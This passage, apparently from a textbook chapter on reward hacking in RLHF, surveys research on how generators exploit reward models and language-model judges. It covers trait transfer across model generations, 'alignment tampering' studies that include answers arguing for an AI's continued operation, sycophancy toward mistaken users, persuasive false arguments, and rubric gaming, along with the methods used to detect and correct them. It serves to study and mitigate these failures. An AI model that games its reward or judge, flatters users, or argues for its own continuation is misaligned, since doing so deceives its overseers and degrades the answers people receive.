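This is consistent with experiments in which models were trained on another model's outputs without a reward for the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They had it continue sequences of numbers, discarded every output that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in its test replies. The model trained to name them did so in every reply, its immediate successor in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%.

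Number sequences are poorly suited to conveying a preference for owls, so it is remarkable that the preference survived at all, but it faded instead of growing. Vo and colleagues also cite an experiment with ordinary text, in which seven traits faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training. The rare runs where a trait grew stronger also produced worse writing.

Reuse alone probably does not explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Some form of selection probably continued, and the Nerdy reward may have been part of it, since OpenAI had not yet identified that reward as the cause when GPT-5.5's training began.

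Reuse can also make a habit spread faster in a later round of reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that two measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted whether it would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour: how common the behaviour was after fine-tuning, and its advantage under the reward. In the earlier example of a pattern with a one-point advantage, if fine-tuning had already raised the pattern from 0.1% to 1% of texts, it would reach half of all texts in about a ninth of the time.

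Removing examples of a habit from the fine-tuning data may not stop it from spreading. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes fine-tuning one Gemini model on another's replies to 10,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model picked up the other's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date had almost no effect. Replacing the replies to those prompts with ones from a different family of models removed the habit. The remaining Gemini replies apparently still carried it, and the replacements gave the model examples of what to do instead.

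Anthropic found that some traits could pass between models with the same base model through texts in which neither language-model classifiers nor its researchers could detect those traits. A filter for creature words would find every "goblin" but leave in the rest of the playful style that came with them.

### A habit that accompanies better answers

A generator's texts can also affect the reward model, because annotators usually compare texts that the generator wrote. If its better answers share some irrelevant habit, the preference data will contain a spurious correlation between that habit and the annotators' preferences.

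To test this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026, *Alignment Tampering*) fine-tuned a generator from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained "can you". Some answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while others did not use the word and told the user to do something harmful. GPT-4.1 ranked four of the generator's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

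In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Twenty people who repeated the exercise on about a thousand prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour answers that mentioned AI. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points over all pairs. When Hahm and colleagues trained the generator against this reward model with PPO, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%. The KL penalty was too weak to do much to prevent this, since β was only 0.001. With best-of-n, the share rose from 20% to 60% at n = 16. GPT-4.1 also judged that the answers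 had improved, so someone who monitored only quality would have thought the run was successful.

The researchers repeated the best-of-n experiment with generators whose good answers promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, spread political or sexist propaganda, or argued for the AI's continued operation. Selection made all nine biases they tested more common.

The habit spread even when the reward model did not favor it. Hahm and colleagues selected among the generator's answers using four published reward models, all of which usually scored an answer without "AI" higher than a similar answer with it. The word still became more common. For one of the four, Skywork-Reward, adding the word to an otherwise similar answer lowered the score by 4.5 points on average. But the generator's own answers with the word scored 31 points higher on average than its answers without it, because its answers without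 the word were so bad.

The formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy explains this. It compares the rewards of the generator's texts with and without the habit, and any other differences between the two groups also affect those rewards. A reward model can therefore penalise the habit in every text and still make it more common, if the texts with the habit are enough better in other ways to outweigh the penalty.

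These reward models would have scored good answers without the word "AI" highest, so selection would have favoured them over good answers with it if the generator had written them often enough. The result therefore depends on how tightly the researchers tied the word to quality. When they made answers with "AI" only slightly better than the others, the share of such answers under best-of-n still rose from 11% to 33%, but it did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

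Training with the biased reward model also spread the habit to generators that had not learned to associate it with quality, but the effect was much smaller. PPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such generator and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

The set-up is very artificial. The researchers planted the link themselves, and in the main experiment they set helpful answers against harmful ones, a far wider gap than most generators produce. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect arises in ordinary training. The generator did not need to know that anyone was training it, though the name "alignment tampering" may suggest a scheming model. OpenAI's goblins may be a natural example of the effect if the most playful replies happened to be the ones that mentioned goblins, but OpenAI has not published enough evidence to tell.

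### When a quirk becomes a defect

OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. It becomes tiresome through repetition, like the reply openings discussed earlier. Suppose a creature word adds 0.2 to the value of a reply for someone who has not seen one lately, but loses value as it becomes familiar. If a share p of replies contain such a word, let each one be worth 0.2 − p. The average effect over all replies is then

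p(0.2 − p),

which is highest when one reply in ten has a creature. If every reply has one, the average effect is −0.8.

Someone rating single replies would value the word at 0.2 every time, so a reward model fitted to those ratings pushes p towards 1. The same problem arises with the "Okay" openings and "galactic" stories from other training runs in 2026, which a later section covers. Some habits do more harm than annoying people. A chatbot that recommends a Tesla to everybody is advertising, even though the recommendation may be good advice in one conversation.

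Comparing two answers does little to correct a habit once it is common, because when both answers share the habit, an annotator's choice between them does not show whether it is wanted. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new preferences on answers from their latest generator, and by the fifth round both answers mentioned AI in 64.5% of all the pairs collected, up from 3.1% in the first.

A habit can also become a defect when it appears in the wrong context, even if it is rare. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from leading chatbots. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. Correcting errors and solving riddles are useful habits elsewhere. Murray and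 colleagues traced similar failures in an open model to accidental patterns in its fine-tuning data, so a faulty reward is not the only cause.

Raters could easily mark down either reply, because each is bad by itself, but only if they were shown replies to that kind of message. The Nerdy reward scored only replies written under the Nerdy prompt, where a goblin was least out of place.

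## Finding the patterns a reward model wrongly favours

Developers prefer to find a flaw in the reward model before it reaches the finished generator. They usually check with a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known labels on which anyone can measure a reward model's accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the question, and handling questions with several equally good answers. The best reward model averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on exact instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

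A reward model's preference for a rare pattern barely affects its average accuracy on a benchmark, as calculated earlier. Accuracy can also fail to reveal a preference for a common pattern. If all four answers to a prompt contain bold text, or none does, a preference for bold text doesn't lower the model's accuracy. If the better answers in the benchmark happen to contain more bold text, the preference even raises it.

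### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar link for code and mathematics. But with only 16 candidates, a pattern found in one text in a thousand would appear among the candidates for just 1.6% of prompts, so a reward model that badly overrated it would still do well.

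Malik and colleagues got different results with reinforcement learning, when they trained one generator with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good generators. The generators did much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the generator or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, even some of the highest-scoring reward models brought little improvement. Malik and colleagues concluded that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

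Earlier studies had similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the generator trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on the first version of RewardBench.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small generators against each of 13 reward models and measured true reward with a gold model, ArmoRM. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though accuracy was measured on the prompts used in training. ArmoRM is a doubtful standard because it strongly favours bold text, but the results were similar with another gold model and with a GPT model as the judge.

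Many ranking errors do no harm, such as putting two bad texts in the wrong order when both score below the generator's average. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all others had −1. Training on these true rewards stalled at the mediocre output. When the researchers gave that output an incorrect reward of −1, training went straight to the best one.

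Shang and colleagues tried a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if every worse text scores below the generator's average score. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but both measures' correlations with those results were below 0.4. Such adjustments can't reveal a pattern that is missing from the test pairs.

### Testing one feature at a time

Two answers in a benchmark usually differ in many ways. In a controlled pair, a researcher changes one feature of an answer and keeps its correctness fixed. If the edit changed nothing else, any difference in the reward model's scores must come from that feature. Comparing the edited answer with a wrong one then shows whether the model's preference outweighs correctness.

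In *One Bias After Another*, researchers at Stanford University ran such tests on five reward models. Three, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, belong to the Skywork family, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

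| Reward model | Short right answer beats wrong one | Long right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Prefers a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
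| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

For the length test, a language model lengthened right answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and did well on the long answers only because it favoured length. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, wrongly favoured short ones. The AllenAI model scored a short wrong answer above a long right one 44% of the time. Padding may justify giving a right answer a lower score, but not a score below that of a wrong answer.

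To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the answer. A hedged right answer should score higher than a wrong answer stated flatly, but hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama preferred the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the one without the hedge more than 99% of the time, although the hedged one was more honest.

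The order of the options in a question also affected accuracy. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last in a list, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. For Skywork-Llama the gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics and at most about three points on the other collections, so testing on a single subject could easily have missed it.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's suggestion to the question. They counted only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so not knowing the answer can't explain why it then sided with a mistaken user. Even the most resistant model sided with the mistaken user 23.7% of the time.

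The last test concerned the style of particular language models and did not use controlled pairs. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable a text was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the text's reward. Across 4,800 texts, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some language models write better than others, so part of this correlation may reflect quality.

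### Removing a direction from the activations

The Stanford researchers then tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations h. The researchers averaged these over examples with a feature, such as hedged answers, and over matching examples without it. If the two averages are m₊ and m₋, the direction from one to the other, scaled to length 1, is

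p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

Here p · h measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of h's component along p. The reward model then computes its score from h′ as usual. To remove several features, the researchers first made the features' directions perpendicular to one another.

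Suppose the activations have two parts, apparent correctness and hedging, and the score is the first minus 0.8 times the second. A hedged right answer at (1, 1) scores 0.2, and an unhedged wrong answer at (0.5, 0) scores 0.5. Removing the hedging direction, (0, 1), from the activations raises the right answer's score to 1 and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.5.

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. The accuracy lost to a hedge fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, so some models now did slightly better on hedged answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long right answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about chance, because the correction removed the one feature it relied on. Position was harder to correct, and Skywork-Llama's gap shrank only from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

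Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction for hedging. The researchers took this as evidence that the correction is safe. It also shows that this fault has little effect on the benchmark score, since repairing a loss of more than 20 points left the average unchanged.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to answers and measured how well the label each reward model scored highest correlated with the answer's correctness. For Skywork-Llama, the correlation stayed at 0.35 after partial removal (α = 0.5) but fell to 0.13 after full removal (α = 1). For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, however, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

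The correction did not work well on sycophancy because agreement with the user is hard to separate from signs of a good answer, which is unsurprising since users are often right. Suppose the score is correctness plus 0.5 times agreement, and the direction found for agreement is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), where the first coordinate is correctness and the second is agreement. Removing that direction from the score would cut a right answer's advantage over an equally agreeable wrong one from 1 to 0.4.

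In the experiments, the correction reduced the larger Skywork-Qwen model's agreement with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0% on a broad collection of reasoning tasks. But when the user was right and the model would have chosen wrongly alone, its agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school mathematics, the correction increased the AllenAI model's agreement with mistaken users from 75.6% to 88.7%. The researchers argue that removing a single direction cannot eliminate sensitivity to style either, because that sensitivity has several sources that vary with the prompt and are hard to separate from content.

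They did not train generators against the corrected reward models. The closest test was best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, where correcting for length raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Searching without a prior guess

All these tests began with someone suspecting a particular feature. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that methods for editing a reward model usually need the bias named in advance, and that the features that matter vary between datasets. The token search described earlier doesn't require a suspected feature, but it covers only one-token answers.

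*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search in which a language model proposes possible biases to test and refines them over repeated rounds. The search recovered known biases and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. The paper reports that refining proposals this way worked better than choosing from a single large batch.

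He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model specifically to explain a reward model's choices. The method has four steps.

1. The explainer reads two answers to a prompt, knowing which scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference.
2. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
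3. The reward model scores both rewrites. An explanation succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. The researchers train the explainer to prefer explanations that succeed in both directions over those that don't.

The test used 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models. For FsfairX, up to 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals succeeded in both directions. GPT-4o, which had supplied the explainer's first training examples, reached 35.6%, and an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes reached 21.1%. Some failures may be the rewriter's fault, but because more than half of even the best explainer's proposals failed in at least one direction, a developer shouldn't trust a plausible explanation without testing it.

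The method found six suspected biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, using only 50 pairs that the model had scored. The model seemed to favour padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details, needless broadening of the topic, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. An example of the last is a forecast of 70% accuracy that also claims "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports. Reward models in the Stanford tests gave lower scores to vague doubt, so a generator trained on both preferences might learn to replace honest hedges with invented figures.

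He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the suspected features. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the suspected features accounted for less than a third of the gain. For the Skywork model they tested, accuracy was only 0.4 points higher with the targeted data than with ordinary data.

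The search can miss patterns in two ways. It explains differences between answers, so it can't find a pattern that both answers share. It also relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to identify which of the reward model's preferences had nothing to do with quality. Many of the preferences were legitimate, such as a preference for answering the question directly, and GPT-5.5 might wrongly classify a preference as legitimate if it has the same one.

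### Mining the preference data

A different approach searches the labelled answers themselves for features that tend to occur with a particular label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled examples and write possible patterns as short computer programs, such as one that tests whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. Their system ran each program on every example and kept the patterns that were associated with a label both in one part of the data and in another part set aside for checking.

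They developed the method for text classifiers but also ran these two stages on RewardBench 2. In the part about keeping to the question, length and formatting were typical of the worse answers. Markdown headings predicted the label in the factual part, as did an instructive opening in the mathematics part. The strongest pattern was the apologetic refusal in the safety part, where the odds of a particular label were 161 times higher with the pattern than without it. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of this benchmark by relying on surface features.

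This analysis didn't involve a reward model, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses these features. In the work on classifiers, the models didn't always rely on statistically valid patterns. When the system edited such patterns out of sentence pairs, it found that one classifier relied on nine of ten and another on only six. The film review classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns tested. Those patterns were words of praise and criticism, which are relevant to judging a review. Refusals may also be relevant to the task, since refusing is often the right reply to a harmful request. The apology is less essential, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score answers higher for containing one.

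In the part about exact instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether that part has no surface patterns or has some that their programs can't express. A short program can count headings, but it cannot recognise flattery or a change of topic. The edits can also change an example's correct label, which happened in six of 100 edited examples checked from the classifier experiments.

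### Watching the generator during training

Tests run before training use texts that someone chose or a search found. During training, the generator produces the texts that matter, and the developer can check them with a judge that is not used to compute the reward. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the scores from the optimised reward model and a second, held-out reward model as a measure of overoptimisation.

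The two scores have different scales, so it makes sense to subtract the reference model's average from each and divide by the spread of the reference model's scores. Some gap is still normal because of lucky errors, so a fall in the independent score is the clearer warning.

A judge model can expose a reward model's bias only if it does not share that bias. GPT-4 Turbo and FsfairX both favour bold text, so if a generator trained against FsfairX began filling its answers with bold text, GPT-4 Turbo might well rate them as better.

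The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model on pairs labelled by a reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty made its answers 28% shorter. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to its own 47.5% of the time without the penalty and 40.2% with it. After a statistical correction for length, the penalty instead raised the win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%. The judge's bias towards longer answers probably explains much of the difference, but some of the lost text may have been useful, and only careful readers could determine how much of it was.

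The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Reading random samples is slow. If a pattern appears in 1% of texts, a reader must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single example rarely looks like a pattern. It is more efficient to read the texts with the highest rewards, where an overrated pattern should be more common, and those on which two judges disagree most.

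Counting words and phrases takes little extra work, because training already produces many texts. If a developer counts every phrase in batches of 10,000 texts, a phrase that initially appears in 0.1% of them will show up about ten times per batch, and about 20 times once its frequency has doubled, long before a casual reader would notice. But a phrase whose true frequency has not changed will also reach 20 by chance in about one batch in 300. A developer who tracks 50,000 phrases that common would get roughly 170 false alarms per batch, so it is better to look for rises that continue over several batches. Counting every phrase also means the developer doesn't have to guess which ones to check. OpenAI's early check included "goblin" only because a researcher had already noticed it.

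The generator's activations may also help detect overoptimised answers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, eight overoptimised answers had clearly different activations from eight normal ones. Because the sample was so small and already sorted into good and bad answers, this shows that activations can differ, but not how reliably they could be used to detect overoptimisation.

Simple checks of length, repetition and language would have caught the two-word summaries, the looping translations and the translations into Korean. Wen and colleagues needed questions with known answers to find the persuasive false arguments their models had learned to write, because those checks would have missed them.

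## Correcting the reward

The most direct remedy for covariate shift is to ask people to judge the text that the generator now writes. Their judgements give the reward model training data for kinds of text that its earlier data did not cover. The new data goes out of date as soon as training resumes, because the generator's text changes again, so developers repeat the process, as the Reddit project did.

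Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed the cycle for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the previous round's generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new generator. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the proxy's scores were much closer to the gold model's. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

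Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining, βd log k for k stages, predicts shrinking gains of this kind. A second stage adds 0.69βd to the true reward, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. The match is loose because the formula assumes that each stage continues from the latest generator, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting each round from the reference model. When they continued from the latest generator, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered. By then its output had become much less varied, so it rarely wrote the better texts that a corrected reward model could have reinforced.

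Proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first proxy, which was also trained on 1,000, so fresh text helps even without more comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Pooling needs no extra labels, but because it reuses earlier comparisons, the proxies train on a total of 10,000 over the four rounds instead of 4,000.

Human annotators may not apply the same standard in every round, as the gold model did. In the Reddit project, people agreed less often about summaries written after reinforcement learning, so each label on those summaries carried less information than a label on the original ones. New labels from the same people also don't correct the reward for falsehoods that persuade them.

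### Combining several reward models

A developer can build an ensemble without new labels by training several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random seed, and combining their scores. This helps with covariate shift because the models tend to score unfamiliar text differently.

Taking the lowest of several models' scores protects better than averaging them against one model overrating a text. Suppose one of five models overrates a pattern by 5 points and the other four score it correctly. The average overrates it by 1 point, which at β = 0.1 is enough to make a rare pattern typical, while the lowest score is correct. Taking the lowest score also penalises disagreement in general. If the five scores for a text are normally distributed around a common value, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below that value, so a text loses more reward the more the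 models disagree about it. However, a good text loses its reward if a single model undervalues it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested rules for combining the scores of several reward models, using a gold reward model in place of human annotators. Cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

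An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share. Suppose each score's error has a shared part with variance τ² and a private part with variance σ². The average of k scores then has an error variance of

τ² + σ²/k,

which stays above τ² however many models the developer adds. Taking the lowest score has the same limit. Five classifiers trained on the 500 mislabelled Sudoku grids would probably all have accepted a final 7. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward gaming, because the members made similar mistakes.

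Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, which had learned from different text. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one worked almost as well by the fourth round as training one model on the pooled data. Pooling still has a practical advantage, since an ensemble has to run every member on every text during training.

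### Training on text that fools the reward model

Annotators can label only text that a generator has already written. Adversarial training tries to find text that the reward model overrates before reinforcement learning does. Bukharin and colleagues added the readable but overrated texts from their search, described earlier, to the reward model's training data as the worse response in new pairs. They reported that reinforcement learning against the retrained model was more stable.

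People don't have to label these pairs, because the search is assumed to return only bad text. That is mostly true, but the human judgements reported earlier suggest that up to about a fifth of the added labels could be wrong.

The method is limited mainly by how it finds examples. It searches for texts on which two reward models disagree, so it tends to miss faults they share. It also finds the faults that are easiest to reach from its own starting point, and an ordinary training run may reach others.

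### Separating quality from coincidence

A coincidental correlation calls for counterexamples. If the developer knows which feature is at fault, the cheapest counterexample is a tie, a pair of equally good texts that differ only in that feature. The label is a coin toss. Write m for the gap between the two texts' scores. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

and its slope is ½ tanh(m/2). The slope is zero when m is zero, so training leaves a tie alone if the model already scores the two texts equally, and otherwise narrows the gap.

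Ties with large gaps therefore account for most of the correction. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) used gap size to choose among candidate ties. In one task, a language model with a billion parameters learned to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the age of the building were only correlated with it. The researchers reversed those correlations in the test data. The model was right 74.6% of the time when they added 500 randomly chosen ties to the training data, and 92.1% of the time when they added the 500 ties with the largest gaps. In a second task, where safe replies tended to contain more emojis, the corresponding figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

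In these experiments, the researchers trained the generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and controlled the coincidental features themselves. Changing one feature without affecting quality is much harder in ordinary text. Removing bold text is simple, but shortening an answer without losing anything useful takes judgement.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the reward without naming the unwanted features in advance. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of a text into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A penalty limits how much information the scored part can hold. One network is trained to predict annotators' choices from the unscored part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail.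 Another network is trained to rebuild the whole representation from both parts, so that information about style or length isn't lost.

The researchers tested CausalRM on mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. Before reinforcement learning, the generator solved 66.9% of the problems. Training against an ordinary reward model raised this to 67.8%, and training against CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. A rival method, InfoRM, was right on 66.1% of test pairs, less than two percentage points below the ordinary reward model, yet training against it cut the generator's accuracy to 48.0%.

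Another test of CausalRM added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in a preference dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. On pairs where the phrase had nothing to do with quality, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

That is a large improvement, but the stated mechanism doesn't explain it. Judging by the phrase alone would have given the right answer on 80% of the altered training pairs, so training on them should have taught the network to use it. Training also removes from the unscored part whatever predicts annotators' choices. Because the phrase predicted them very well, this would tend to move it into the scored part. Without knowing why CausalRM ignored this phrase, a developer can't tell which other features it would ignore.

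Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, took a related approach. Their score is a sum over many factors,

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where θₖ measures how strongly factor k is present in a text and Φₖ is the weight of that factor in all texts. None of these numbers can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers hoped that coincidental features would be among those that lose their weight. On test pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. But this pressure mainly removes factors that contribute little to predicting choices, so a coincidental feature that predicts them well could keep its weight.

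The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a Llama model before it was trained with the new reward model and one from after. On average they preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. The comparison also doesn't show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have worked as well. The two trained generators each improved on five of eight standard tests and got worse on the other three.

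### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A rubric avoids coincidental correlations in preference data by not learning from preferences at all. The reward is the weighted share of its written criteria that a language-model judge accepts:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Length earns nothing unless a criterion asks for it or the judge is biased towards it.

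Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained with rubrics exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the other used a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading language models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only.

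To separate learning from gaming, they measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the generator's apparent new gains came from gaming the judge. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

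The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a point that was on topic but wasn't the one required. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions. Using a stronger judge therefore reduces this kind of gaming, but each answer costs more to grade.

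Using a stronger judge does much less to correct for omissions in the rubric. After a generator was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred its answers to the original generator's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained generator's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

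Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The generator's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The faithfulness experiment produced the opposite failure, with summaries only two words long.

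The panel's judgments without the rubric come from language models, which often favour longer answers. Here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. However, the researchers had asked them to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, which may have made them penalise length more. The link between rubric contents and worse answers is also a correlation, since the researchers did not train a generator on rubrics that gave more weight to errors.

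They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As a generator learns to satisfy the rubric, the two probabilities should move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric scores. With the cheap judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. But because the measure tracks rubric scores, it would not reveal what the rubric omits.

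### Scoring on part of the rubric

A generator can easily learn to exploit a criterion that earns the same reward at every training step, especially if the criterion applies to every prompt. For example, an answer that opens with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well-organized" whatever the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random part of each rubric at every step. They scored all answers to the same prompt at a given step on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

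Dropping criteria does not change which answers earn more on average. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is kept with probability one half, both answers have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. The method makes the reward for a trick that exploits one criterion noisier than the reward for a broadly better answer, and this noise should slow the trick's spread. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

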